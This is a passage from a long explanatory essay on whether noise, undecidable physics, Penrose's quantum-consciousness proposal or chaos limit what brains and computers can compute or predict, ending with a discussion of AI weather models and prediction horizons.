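Moore's point can store an unlimited tape only because its coordinates have unlimited digits. If something disturbs the point by one part in a million, only about the first 20 binary digits of each coordinate survive, because 2²⁰ is about a million. The machine can then read only about 20 cells on each side of its head, and as the head moves outwards, it reaches cells whose contents are lost. Cardona and colleagues write the digits in base 3, which leaves gaps between the codes of different tapes. With the same disturbance, their coding would keep only about 12 cells on each side.

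Greater precision adds little memory, because each extra cell requires twice the precision. On a table a metre wide, a position accurate to the width of an atom would store about 33 cells on each side. A memory chip avoids this problem by storing each bit in a separate component, so engineers can add memory without measuring anything more precisely.

Noise can also make some noncomputable quantities computable. Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2012), in *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics*, studied systems that follow a computable rule inside a bounded, finite-dimensional region. They asked what fraction of its time such a system spends in each part of the region in the long run. Without noise, for some computable rules in one dimension, no algorithm can compute any of the possible long-run distributions.

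Braverman and colleagues then added noise, so that after each step the state lands at a random point within a small distance ε of where the rule would have put it. They prove that for almost every ε, an algorithm can compute each of the system's basic long-run distributions, the ones that are not mixtures of others. Roughly, the noise blurs every detail much smaller than ε, so the algorithm can divide the region into a finite grid and calculate the chance of moving from each cell to every other. Those chances are enough to estimate how often the system visits each cell.

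The calculation can also be reasonably fast. If the system has only one long-run distribution and the rule is quick to compute, each extra decimal digit of accuracy multiplies the computing time by at most a fixed factor. If the noise follows a bell curve and the rule meets a further condition, digits finer than the noise take much less computing time.

The theorem is about the system's statistics, while noise makes its individual paths harder to predict. Braverman and colleagues compare this with the weather. Forecasters may not know whether it will rain this Wednesday, but they can give a fairly accurate range of temperatures for a date next year. If the noise follows a bell curve, it has some chance of moving the state anywhere, so the state is certain to enter every region eventually. The answer to "Will it ever enter A?" is then yes, and the useful question is how often it does.

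Braverman and colleagues conjecture that even a little noise destroys noncomputable behaviour in any system with finitely many dimensions. The one robust exception they know of is an ordinary computer with unlimited memory, which would need unlimited dimensions because each added component adds one. Later work measured how much computing power survives noise. *Tight space-noise tradeoffs in computing the ergodic measure* (2015) studies how much memory is needed to compute a system's long-run statistics at a given level of noise. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) reports a more general principle. If a physical system can carry only s bits of information from one moment to the next, it can compute only what a Turing machine could with memory that grows as a fixed power of s, even in unlimited time. Mathematicians have proved this for several kinds of motion and noise in bounded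 regions, but not for all physical systems.

The long-run behaviour of a noisy system with limited memory is therefore computable, like a phone's, though sometimes intractable. A system with 20 bits of memory has only about a million possible states. A brain described by tens of billions of numbers, each readable to one part in a million, would hold hundreds of billions of bits or more, and no computer could go through all its possible states. For systems that size, noise may make long-run behaviour decidable but still intractable to compute.

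### Computational irreducibility

The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is to run it or simulate it step by step. Compound interest is reducible, because a formula gives the balance after 500 years without calculating the balance for each earlier year. Moore connects his result with Wolfram's idea, since no general method can skip to the end of every path in Moore's systems.

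Particular paths may still have shortcuts that predict them without simulating every step. In Moore's example, the tape …0001.1000… never changes, and some other tapes repeat every seven steps. The busy beaver collaboration found rules for skipping enormous numbers of steps in the record-holding six-state machine. A universal system can behave simply from many starting points, so a proof that it has no general shortcut does not show that there is none for a particular case.

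Irreducible processes can be computable. In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Simon gives the example of the Game of Life, played on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Any laptop can apply these rules, but one generally has to run the game to see what a pattern will become. Simon grants that complex systems may have no good models if a good model has to predict a system without simulating it in full, but those systems could still be computations themselves.

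If brains are irreducible, nobody could predict what a brain would think much faster than by going through the steps. But programmers who knew the steps and had a fast enough computer could still run them, so evidence of irreducibility would not show that computers cannot do what brains do.

Undecidable motion inside a brain would not give it powers beyond those of a Turing machine either. Moore's particle carries out a machine's steps one by one, so it does not solve the halting problem. Someone who has watched it for a year without seeing it enter region A knows no more than someone who has watched the machine. If the digits of the starting point already recorded, step by step, whether the machine has stopped, shifting them past the dot would reveal the answer. But as Cardona and colleagues point out, nobody can construct that whole sequence in general, because working out its digits means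 running the machine.

### Predicting such systems from the inside

Suppose a harbour master wants to know whether a drifting buoy will ever enter a shipping lane. If the sea were one of Cardona and colleagues' ideal fluids, no method could give her the right answer for every starting position. This would be true whether she used a computer or worked by hand, because a person following a definite method is carrying out an algorithm. David Wolpert, who studies the limits of knowledge at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that undecidable physical systems "place major limitations on what we humans can come up with". None of the constructions is evidence that people escape these limits.

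The harbour master wants to know whether the buoy will enter the lane by Friday, and probably doesn't need to know whether it ever will. She can find out by running a computable model up to Friday, if its starting state is precise enough. She can also anchor the buoy, which makes the long-run question easy. If she lets it drift, her main difficulty is that she cannot measure the real sea precisely. This sets a prediction horizon, the time after which her forecast's error becomes too large to tolerate.

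## Whether brains or machines could use noncomputable physics

Moore's particle and the ideal fluids have undecidable long-run behaviour, but *Computability in Quantum Mechanics* treats this as routine, because their state at any given time is computable from the initial data. To outdo every Turing machine, a brain or device would need a rarer kind of process, one whose state at a definite time is noncomputable, and a way to start it correctly and read the result. In 1981 the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that the wave equation has a solution that seems to describe such a process.

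### A sound wave that no program can follow

Pour-El and Richards studied the three-dimensional wave equation, which describes sound in idealized air. They found an initial wave that is computable, meaning that a program can give the pressure at any computable point to any desired accuracy. One unit of time later, the wave is no longer computable.

1. Choose an initial pattern in which the pressure depends only on the distance from a centre. The equation implies that after one unit of time, the pressure at the centre equals the initial pressure at distance 1 plus the initial slope there. The slope is the rate at which pressure changes with distance.
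2. Number all programs. For each program i that stops, after s steps, add a very fine ripple around distance 1. At distance 1 exactly, its pressure is 0 and its slope is 2^(−i). Its pressure never exceeds 2^(−i−s) anywhere.
3. The pattern is computable. To find the pressure to within 2^(−n), run the first n programs for n steps each, and ignore the ripples of all the others, which are too small to matter.
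4. After one unit of time, the pressure at the centre is the sum of all the slopes, which is the sum of 2^(−i) over every program i that stops.
5. No program can compute this sum. If one could, we could run all programs side by side and add 2^(−j) whenever a program j stops, until less than 2^(−i) was missing from the sum. If program i was still running, it would never stop, because stopping would add too much. This would solve the halting problem.

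If program 3 stops after 1,000 steps, its ripple has a pressure of at most 2^(−1003), which no instrument could detect. But the ripple closes in on the centre from every direction at once and adds 1/8 to the pressure there.

The difficulty comes from the slope, and it also affects electronic circuits whose output depends on how quickly the input voltage changes. In *On non-detectability of non-computability and the degree of non-computability*, Boche and Pohl (2022) prove that no simulation program can reliably warn an engineer that a slope is noncomputable, even if the program may run forever on inputs that need no warning. They think this answers the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's question of whether a machine can recognize a problem that only a human can solve. But their theorem does not show that a human can solve it, and an engineer who has only the same description of the voltage has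 no general method for finding the slope either.

### Why the wave does not make a computer

Someone who could produce Pour-El and Richards's wave and measure it one unit of time later might learn something that no Turing machine can compute. In *non-computable waves*, Weihrauch (2000) considered three ways to try this.

If she tried to produce the initial wave exactly, she couldn't confirm by measurement that she had succeeded. Measurements can guarantee only finitely many facts about the wave, such as the pressure in some place being within a certain range, and infinitely many different waves fit those facts.

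She could instead produce a series of waves whose pressures match the intended pattern more and more closely. This fails because waves with nearly the same pressures can have very different slopes. Each attempt may include stray ripples too faint to notice but steep enough to change the result, so her measurements at the centre need not approach any value.

If she matched the slopes as well as the pressures, the results would approach the noncomputable value. But the slope at distance 1 is the number the experiment was supposed to reveal, and no program can compute it.

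Weihrauch and Zhong (1999) proved this last point in *The Wave Propagator Is Turing Computable*. If the input describes the initial slopes as well as the pressures, a computer can find the later pressures. They also proved that the solution is computable in Sobolev spaces, which measure the difference between two waves by an average over space. A sharp peak that occupies a tiny region then counts for little, so small differences at the start remain small. This agrees with a general theorem of Pour-El and Richards that, roughly, a process of this type preserves computability if it never multiplies small differences by more than a fixed factor, and whether it meets that condition depends on how one measures the differences.

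The equation is therefore noncomputable only for someone who knows the pressures but not the slopes, and that person cannot prepare the wave. Campero and colleagues cite Pour-El and Richards among their evidence that analogue computers can solve some equations that digital ones cannot. Weihrauch's analysis counts against this use of the result, since an analogue computer must also be prepared in an initial state. He considers it very unlikely that the wave could compute anything a Turing machine cannot, though he admits it is unclear how much argument is needed to show that an experiment is impossible.

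Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026) point out in *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?* that mathematicians have proved undecidability in models of physics, not in nature, and that every such proof relies on some form of infinity, such as unlimited space or precision. Whether the conclusions hold for real matter depends on whether those infinities physically exist.

### Neural networks with infinitely many digits

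A weight in a neural network is a number that sets how strongly one unit affects another. At each step, every unit multiplies each output it receives by the corresponding weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into its own output. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets*, proved that networks whose weights are fractions can simulate every Turing machine. About 1,000 units are enough to simulate a universal Turing machine. A single unit's output can hold the whole tape, much as the coordinates of Moore's particle do.

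Siegelmann (1993), in *Analog Computation Via Neural Networks*, found that neural networks whose weights can be any real numbers can answer any list of yes-or-no questions if they have exponential time. For example, the kth binary digit of a weight could be 1 if program k stops and 0 if it does not. A network can find the answer for program k by repeatedly doubling the number and removing the part before the point, which reads one digit at a time, until it reaches the kth digit. The digits could also store the answers to any other list of yes-or-no questions. There are about a million questions of 20 bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of digits the network may have to read, so the time needed grows exponentially. With less time, the networks are weaker, but they can still do some things that no Turing machine can.

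Martin Davis, the logician who gave the halting problem its present form, objected in *The Myth of Hypercomputation* (2004) that such a network gives noncomputable answers only because somebody has put noncomputable information into it. The network in the example reads its answers from a table without working any of them out. A theorem in *Computational Power of Neural Networks* (Balcázar, Gavaldà and Siegelmann, 1997) supports this objection by showing that a network's power depends on how much information its weights contain, and that weights with more information allow it to solve more problems.

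A defender could answer that nature might supply the information, so nobody would have to put it in. Siegelmann (1996) holds that physical systems evolve according to the actual values of their constants, not a list of binary digits. Since almost all real numbers are noncomputable, a physical quantity with infinitely many digits would probably be noncomputable too. But it would almost certainly not contain a useful table. A coin tossed forever would also produce a noncomputable sequence with probability 1, yet in 1956 Claude Shannon and three colleagues proved that a machine with a fair coin cannot compute any function that it could not compute without one. A network would need a weight that encoded the halting problem, and its owner would have no general way to recognize one. She could check the digits for programs that stop by running them, but while a program was still running, she would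 have to take its digit on trust.

The digits also have to stay accurate despite noise. Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in 1998 that any amount of analogue noise reduces networks of this kind to the power of finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states and no tape. A finite automaton can determine whether a string contains an even number of 1s, because it only has to store "even" or "odd". It cannot determine whether a string of any length contains as many 0s as 1s, because the difference it has to store may grow without limit.

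Noise that can move the network's state almost anywhere, as bell-curve noise can, does even more damage. Maass and Sontag found, in *Analog neural nets with Gaussian or other common noise distributions*, that a network with such noise cannot even do everything a finite automaton can. For example, it cannot keep track of whether a count is even or odd over strings of unlimited length, because the noise will eventually wipe out whatever it remembered from the start. The network therefore loses the extra power that infinitely many digits seemed to offer. The theorem does not show that brains are less powerful than computers, since an ordinary laptop would also make an error eventually.

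### A computer that sees the end of time

Some proposals do not depend on infinite precision. *Zuse's Thesis, Gandy's Thesis, and Penrose's Thesis* (Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak, 2018) describes a pair of ordinary digital computers that might use general relativity to solve the halting problem. The theory permits spacetimes in which one computer can run forever and its entire run lies in the past of a traveller whose clock has advanced by only an hour.

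1. The traveller carries the first computer, which receives a program and writes down "never stops".
2. It sends the program to the second computer, which runs it for as long as necessary and sends back a signal if it stops.
3. If a signal arrives, the first computer changes its answer to "stops".
4. After an hour, the answer is correct. If the program was ever going to stop, the signal has already arrived.

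A computer with an ordinary deadline cannot conclude from silence that no signal will come, because one may still be on its way. István Németi and his colleagues propose getting around this limit with a huge, slowly rotating black hole, and argue that nothing in accepted physics forbids it. Other physicists and philosophers see serious problems with the proposal. The computer sending the signal would need unlimited memory and could never break down.

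If the pair worked, it would be a hypercomputer that solved a problem no person can solve, because the method relies on a black hole and human brains don't contain one. It therefore wouldn't support the view that people surpass machines.

### Penrose and Hameroff's proposal

Penrose argues from Gödel's theorem that human understanding is noncomputable, so he needs a noncomputable physical process that could occur in a brain. The established physics of atoms does not seem to provide one. A brain consists mostly of electrons and atomic nuclei that attract and repel one another electrically. John Baez proved in 1983 that the quantum state of any such collection of particles changes in a computable way, as Pratt (2008) mentions in *Godel's First Incompleteness Theorem as it possibly relates to Physics*. According to Weihrauch, Ning Zhong has also shown that the basic equation of quantum mechanics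 has computable solutions for a single particle.

Copeland and colleagues think that current quantum mechanics might allow noncomputable behaviour. They cite a 2015 proof by Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf about the spectral gap, the difference between a material's lowest energy level and the next one. No algorithm can determine from the forces between neighbouring atoms whether an infinite sheet of them has such a gap. As a finite sheet grows, its behaviour may suddenly change at a size that no program can compute in general. But Cubitt and his colleagues describe their model material as highly artificial, and it does not resemble brain tissue.

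Penrose instead expects a new theory to replace part of quantum mechanics. A quantum particle can be in a superposition, a combination of two states such as being here and being there. A measurement finds the particle in only one of the places, and the standard theory gives just the probability of each. This change from two possibilities to one is called collapse. Penrose proposes that gravity causes it even when nobody makes a measurement, after a time of about

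τ ≈ ħ / E_G.

Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, about 10^(−34) joule-seconds. If an object is in a superposition of two places, E_G is roughly the energy needed to move two copies of it from the same position to those two places against their gravitational attraction. The collapse comes sooner if the object has more mass or the places are further apart.

The anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggested that this happens in microtubules, hollow tubes of the protein tubulin that help give cells their shape. In the 1990s, he and Penrose developed a theory called orchestrated objective reduction, or "Orch OR". According to the theory, superpositions spread across the microtubules of many neurons, and each collapse produces a moment of consciousness. They estimated that a superposition of about a billion tubulins would last half a second, and one of 20 billion only 25 milliseconds. The shorter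 time matches the brain's electrical rhythm of about 40 cycles a second.

The formula specifies when a collapse happens but not which possibility remains. Penrose suggests that this choice is noncomputable instead of random, and this is the only part of the theory that would let a brain do something a Turing machine can't. He has no equation for the choice and attributes it to laws not yet discovered.

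Copeland and colleagues also doubt that physicists can learn what to look for from Penrose's logical argument. Suppose the brain contained a process that solved the halting problem for Turing machines. Turing imagined such a device in 1939 and called it an oracle. A machine with an oracle has its own halting problem, which it cannot solve, so Penrose's reasoning would prove that people are not machines of this kind either. The same reasoning applies to stronger and weaker oracles. If the argument works at all, it therefore excludes every noncomputable mechanism Penrose could specify. His physical hypothesis could still be true, but the evidence for it would have to come from experiments.

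### What the experiments test

Most critics of Orch OR have focused on how long a superposition could last in a warm, wet brain. Collisions with surrounding molecules destroy superpositions, a process called decoherence. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that a superposition in a microtubule would survive for about 10^(−13) seconds, 250 billion times shorter than 25 milliseconds.

In 2002 Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski replied that Tegmark had analysed a different model, in which the parts of the superposition lie further apart than in Orch OR. With their own figures, his formula gave 10^(−5) to 10^(−4) seconds, which is at least 250 times too short. They argued that the gel around microtubules might shield them from disturbances and make the superposition last another thousand times longer. That would be enough, but the estimate depends on a formula that they considered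 unsuitable for Orch OR. Both sides relied on calculations and had not measured such a superposition in a neuron.

Experiments since then have tested separate parts of the theory.

- **Collapse by gravity.** If gravity makes particles collapse at random moments, it may also jolt them, and jolted charged particles give off faint radiation. In 2021 Sandro Donadi and colleagues reported a search for this radiation with a germanium detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. They found too little for the simplest version of the theory, which Lajos Diósi had worked out independently of Penrose. Penrose's own version does not specify any jolts, so it survives this test.
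- **Quantum effects in microtubules.** In 2024 Nathan Babcock and colleagues reported that tryptophan, a component of tubulin, appears to emit ultraviolet light collectively when it is part of a microtubule, which is a quantum effect at ordinary temperatures. The emission is over within billionths of a second. It does not show that large superpositions of tubulin last for milliseconds.
- **Microtubules and consciousness.** Also in 2024, Sana Khan and colleagues gave rats a drug that stabilizes microtubules before they gave them an anaesthetic gas. The rats took about a minute longer on average to lose consciousness. Microtubules may therefore play some part in anaesthesia, but they also transport materials inside neurons, so a drug that alters them could have this effect without any quantum superposition.

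None of these experiments tests noncomputability. Even if physicists observed a superposition of a billion tubulins collapsing at the predicted time, the outcome might still be random, as in standard quantum mechanics. No record of such outcomes, however long, could show directly that they followed a noncomputable rule, because any finite record is computable. The evidence would have to come indirectly, from a precise theory that passed many other tests and also implied that some outcomes were noncomputable. Penrose has not provided such a theory. In 2018 Copeland and colleagues knew of no empirical evidence for his claim about the brain, although they considered it a serious hypothesis.

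### Continuous signals and noisy neurons

Even without exotic physics, brains differ from digital computers in that their signals vary continuously. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing accepted that the nervous system is not a machine with discrete states, and that a small error about the size of an incoming impulse could make a large difference to the outgoing one. But he argued that a digital computer could give answers that an interrogator could not tell apart from those of a continuous machine. For example, it could imitate an analogue calculating device that gives slightly inaccurate results. When asked for the value of π, the digital computer could choose at random between 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06.

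The computer in this example produces the same kinds of answers as an analogue device, with the same frequencies, but it does not predict which value a particular device would give. Matching the frequencies is enough for a machine that has to match human performance, but not for one that has to reproduce a particular person's next thought.

Turing was less confident about the physics than this reply may suggest. According to Copeland and colleagues, he said in a 1951 BBC radio lecture that the brain's quantum-mechanical nature might make it impossible for any computer to simulate the brain.

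Neuroscientists have since measured how strongly brains amplify small disturbances. For *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding in cortex* (2010), Michael London and colleagues recorded from neurons in the part of a rat's cortex that processes touch from the whiskers. They estimated that one extra spike, the brief electrical pulse a neuron sends, causes about 28 more in the neurons that receive it. If each of those 28 had the same effect, hundreds more would soon follow.

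This makes a brain very hard to predict spike by spike, but it also makes brains unlikely to use the distant digits of a voltage. London and colleagues calculated that the amplification makes a neuron's voltage vary by a few thousandths of a volt, and that this variation carries no information. They concluded that the cortex probably relies mainly on the rate at which neurons fire, since a neuron that fires 50 times in a second instead of 49 sends nearly the same message. A brain that works this way gets reliable results by averaging over its fine details. The networks that surpass Turing machines depend on those details, because a single wrong digit in the weight can make an answer wrong.

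A supporter of Penrose could say that neurons would amplify the effects of noncomputable events. If such an event changed one spike, the change would spread through 28 more and might eventually affect the animal's behaviour. This is possible, but the neurons would amplify every random disturbance as well. For noncomputable events to make the animal more intelligent, its brain would need some way to tell their effects from those of noise.

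### Building AGI on noncomputable physics

In *Artificial General Intelligence, Noncomputability, and Dynamical Systems*, Mikki (2023) wants engineers to use noncomputability to build AGI, whereas most people who think that minds are noncomputable use the idea to argue against AGI. He accepts Penrose's conclusion that no Turing machine could be an AGI, and proposes instead a network of interacting agents that either runs on noncomputable physics or has an infinite structure. He suggests combining this with two features of quantum theory, its unusual rules of probability and its links between distant objects. He also gives a mathematical framework for systems whose next state depends on their history as well as their present state.

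Only two of these ingredients, noncomputable physics and an infinite structure, could take the network beyond Turing machines. A computer can handle dependence on history by storing the history, and it can calculate quantum probabilities, although the calculation is often intractable. Nobody has found noncomputable physics, and an infinite structure can't be built from a finite number of parts. Penrose's argument also motivates the proposal, and if that argument fails, there is no reason to think that an AGI would need noncomputable physics.

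Mikki points out that if a brain uses a noncomputable process, then matter can carry out that process, and engineers might learn to build a device that does the same. Even proof that brains use noncomputable physics would therefore not rule out AGI on other hardware, a point that critics of AGI often miss.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects ordinary computers to be enough. Walczak's *Demis Hassabis Is Wrong About Computability* quotes him as saying on the company's podcast that "Nobody's found anything in the universe that's non-computable so far". Hassabis describes DeepMind's work as an attempt to find the limit of what can be computed. His claim fits the evidence, though observations alone could not have revealed a noncomputable process. It is a sensible working assumption for engineers, and Mikki would need to find a specific exception to it.

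Hassabis also suggested that everything in the universe might be computationally tractable, which is a much stronger claim. His example was protein folding, where DeepMind's programs predict shapes that nobody could find by trying every possibility. He acknowledged that colleagues who work on quantum computing expect that modelling some quantum systems will require quantum computers. That would limit only how fast classical computers could model those systems, because a Turing machine, given enough time, can compute anything a quantum computer can.

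Walczak objects that no recipe reliably determines whether a joke will land or whether a line of research is worth pursuing. He thinks people have some mechanism for sensing which new ideas will work, and that nobody knows how to give it to a Turing machine. But a mechanism that nobody understands may still be computable, and Walczak gives no proof that this one isn't. His examples are mainly about the difficulty of predicting how other people will react. Comedians also have this difficulty, so they test new material in small clubs before touring.

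## How chaos limits prediction, for people and for machines

If the currents that carry the buoy are chaotic, a short formula estimates the harbour master's prediction horizon.

### The horizon formula

Let ε be the error in the starting state and λ the Lyapunov exponent. After a time t, the error has grown to about

ε × e^(λt).

The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches δ, the largest error that the forecaster can tolerate. Solving ε × e^(λT) = δ for T gives the prediction horizon:

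T ≈ (1/λ) ln(δ/ε).

Suppose the error in the buoy's position doubles every six hours, and the harbour master needs to know the position to within a kilometre. If she measures it to within 10 metres at the start, her forecast lasts about 40 hours. Measuring to within a metre extends this to about 60 hours, and measuring to within 10 centimetres extends it to about 80. Each tenfold improvement adds about 20 hours, because T depends on the logarithm of ε.

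The logistic map is a standard example of chaos. It replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with rx(1 − x), where r is a constant. With r = 4, a sequence that starts at 0.3 continues 0.84, 0.5376, 0.9943, 0.0225. If we write x as sin²(πθ), each step doubles θ, which is the doubling rule again. Errors in θ also double at every step, so λ is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Ordinary computer arithmetic stores x with an error ε of about 10⁻¹⁶. With a tolerance δ of 0.1, δ/ε is 10¹⁵. Its natural logarithm is 34.5, and dividing by 0.69 gives a horizon of about 50 steps. Each extra bit of precision halves ε and adds one step. A forecast of 100 steps would need a starting error of about 10⁻³¹.

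A faster computer would not help predict step 1,000, because the calculation needs digits of θ that nobody could measure. With those digits, we could skip the intermediate steps by multiplying θ by 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and dropping the whole-number part, so this map is chaotic without being computationally irreducible.

### What remains predictable after the horizon

Even when the logistic map's value at step 1,000 is unpredictable, a forecaster can say that it has about a 20 per cent chance of being below 0.1, because from almost every starting point the map spends about that share of its steps there in the long run. Researchers often call a forecast of the path itself "weather" and a forecast of such statistics "climate", even when the system is not the atmosphere.

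Programmers usually estimate these statistics by running the rule for millions of steps. This may be justified even though the computed path goes wrong after about 50 steps, because a path that is wrong for its own starting point may be nearly right for another. For example, suppose a computer doubles 0.3 to get 0.6, then makes a small mistake and continues with 0.201 instead of 0.2. Its path is 0.3, 0.6, 0.201, 0.402, 0.804. The true path from 0.30025 is 0.30025, 0.6005, 0.201, 0.402, 0.804, which stays within 0.0005 of the computed one.

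This is called shadowing. For the doubling rule, it works however many small errors the computer makes. We can work backwards from the last computed state, choosing at each step whichever of the two possible earlier states is closer to the computed one. Each step backwards halves distances, so the errors cannot build up. The shadowing lemma gives a similar guarantee for hyperbolic systems, in which nearby paths separate or converge at definite rates in every direction. Many chaotic systems are not hyperbolic, and the guarantee may fail for them.

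Shadowing does not extend the prediction horizon, because the forecaster wanted the path from 0.3 and got the path from 0.30025. It does not always give the right statistics either, because the true path that the computer follows can be very atypical. Under the doubling rule, for example, each step uses up one binary digit, so after a little over 50 steps the computer has none left and outputs 0 forever.

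### Models that learn chaos from examples

A forecaster without a system's equations can try to learn its behaviour from data. Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025), in *Panda*, trained a single neural network to forecast many chaotic systems. They began with 129 known systems, such as the double pendulum, changed their settings at random, linked them in pairs and kept the combinations that passed several tests for chaos. This produced about 20,000 training systems. They tested the network on about 9,300 others, all built from known systems that they had kept out of the training data.

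Panda forecast new systems from only a short stretch of each, more accurately than several other pretrained models, some of them larger. It also forecast recordings of a real double pendulum, a crawling worm and a set of electronic circuits. Lai and colleagues found that, with a fixed amount of training data, errors on new systems fell as the number of different training systems rose. Another pretrained model, *ChaosNexus* (2025), forecast weather data without training on it and did better than models trained on up to 473,000 samples.

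Some learned models forecast chaotic systems for many times 1/λ. The formula allows this because 1/λ is only the time an error takes to grow by a factor of e, about 2.7. With ordinary computer precision, the logistic map's prediction horizon is about 35 times 1/λ.

Beyond the horizon, Panda's forecasts eventually flatten towards the average. Another model, Chronos, tends to repeat patterns from the data it has just received. Such repetition can match a system's long-run statistics well, because chaotic paths keep returning close to the same cycles. *Context parroting* (2025) reports that copying a similar stretch from the recent past beats pretrained models at forecasting chaotic systems that are new to them. A good forecast is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the rule behind the data.

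Learned models can also reproduce the climate of an unfamiliar system. The model in *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics* (Hemmer and Durstewitz, 2025) does this from a short sample, without retraining, but has severe difficulty when the statistics change over time or the system reaches a tipping point. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) tested Panda on a simulated food chain that can collapse. Panda followed the populations accurately for several cycles but failed to predict the collapse. Failures of this kind occur because the recent past contains too little information about what comes next, and Lyapunov exponents do not explain them.

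### AI weather models and the butterfly effect

Physics-based weather models calculate how the atmosphere changes from its equations of motion. AI weather models learn from about 40 years of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead, then repeat that step to forecast further. The AI models now beat the best physics-based ones on many common measures, as Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, although an older estimate held that forecasting from data alone would need about 10³⁰ years of records.

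The US weather agency, NOAA, has put such models into daily use. Jacobs reports in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power* that one of them produces a 16-day forecast with 0.3 per cent of the computing power of the agency's main physics-based model. The expected gain in range is much smaller, at most 18 to 24 hours. This fits the horizon formula, in which using less computing power does not extend the range.

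Forecasts for later weeks cannot follow individual storms, so they must focus on what changes slowly. *S2S-JEPA* (Dong and Mengaldo, 2026) trained a model to predict only these slow components. The model performs about as well as the physics-based forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, and better on several measures five to six weeks ahead. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) announced the centre's own experimental AI forecasts for up to six weeks ahead. Longer runs are less reliable. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) ran nine AI models for a simulated year. Some became unstable, some drifted and some stopped reproducing the seasons.

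Meteorologists distinguish ordinary chaos from a stronger "butterfly effect". In ordinary chaos, which the horizon formula describes, halving the starting error always adds the same amount of time, so precise enough measurements could extend a forecast to any length. But in physics-based simulations of the atmosphere, smaller errors grow faster, so each halving adds less time than the one before. If the first halving added a day, the next half a day, the next a quarter, and so on, even endless halvings would add only two days in total. *Can AI-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) describes how tiny disturbances first grow in storm clouds and then spread, affecting even the largest weather patterns after about two weeks.

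None of the AI weather models that Selz and Craig tested reproduced the faster growth of small errors in a physically consistent way. In some models, small errors grew no faster, and there was no sign of a fundamental limit to prediction. In others, small errors did grow fast early on, but Selz and Craig traced that growth to numerical noise.

In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) examined four newer models that produce many possible forecasts at once. They took 50 forecasts from each model, all starting on 26 June 2021, and measured how much the winds differed among those 50. In every model, the differences moved from small to large scales, as they should. But in one, NeuralGCM, differences at scales of about 400 kilometres were at first less than a tenth as strong as they should have been, and they did not quickly catch up. In the other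 three, differences at that scale were already as large as they could get at the start, so the test could not show whether smaller differences would have grown fast enough.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues offer an explanation for why AI models are accurate but do not show the butterfly effect. They trained networks of identical design on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well, and small errors grew at a steady rate. When the training data included all the variables at every time step, the networks showed something like the butterfly effect, but their forecast errors were about seven times larger. The networks trained on only the slow variables had learned the average influence of the fast ones without their rapid error growth.

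The same trade-off appeared in Pangu-Weather, a model by Chinese engineers. The version with a 24-hour time step gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. In the version with a one-hour step, small errors grew much faster, and forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. The one-hour version also feeds its output back into itself 24 times as often, so some of the loss may come from mistakes that accumulate for other reasons. All these models are still chaotic, because small differences grow exponentially in them. They lack only the extra growth of the smallest errors. The 9.3 days is also well within the accepted limit of about two weeks.

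### Hindcasts that last a month

One result seems to exceed the limit. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) took 732 starting states from 2020 and repeatedly adjusted each one until the forecast from GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model, matched the weather that followed as closely as possible. The average error at ten days fell by 86 per cent. In 61 cases that they calculated more precisely, the forecasts kept practical skill for 27.5 days and some measurable skill for 33. They argue that the atmosphere's large-scale patterns are probably predictable for at least that long.

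These are hindcasts, because finding the right starting state requires already knowing the next month's weather. Vonich and Hakim say they have no way to find that state in advance. The adjusted states might compensate for faults in GraphCast instead of correcting the measurements. When they gave the same states to Pangu-Weather, the improvement was much smaller and peaked at 21 per cent on the fourth day.

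In a later paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting states unchanged and adjusted GraphCast itself, separately for each of 36 forecasts. A correction with only 90,112 adjustable numbers, a tiny fraction of the model's size, again reduced the error at ten days by 86 per cent. We therefore cannot tell from a close fit to past weather whether the measurements or the model had been wrong.

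They then allowed a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both models. Averaged over ten days, the adjusted states reduced GraphCast's error by 31 per cent, down from 79, and Pangu-Weather's by 21 per cent, up from 14. Most of GraphCast's original gain had therefore been specific to GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim say that their new results raise doubts about whether the 30-day hindcasts reveal a longer natural limit, and they ask where "meaningful shadowing" ends and overfitting begins.

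The shadowing lemma does not settle that, because it compares a computed path with a true path of the same rule, and GraphCast follows a different rule from the atmosphere. If the limit turns out to be a month, forecasters still will not be able to predict the weather beyond that, and they will still have to find the right starting state without knowing the future.

### Whether an agent can compute its own horizon

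Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, combines chaos with undecidability. He claims that no agent with computable reasoning can, in general, compute its own prediction horizon, which he defines as the longest time for which its predictions stay within δ of the truth from every starting state. He begins with a lower bound on the error,

error after time t ≥ C × ε × e^(λt),

where C is a constant, and he states it without any condition on the starting state or the time.

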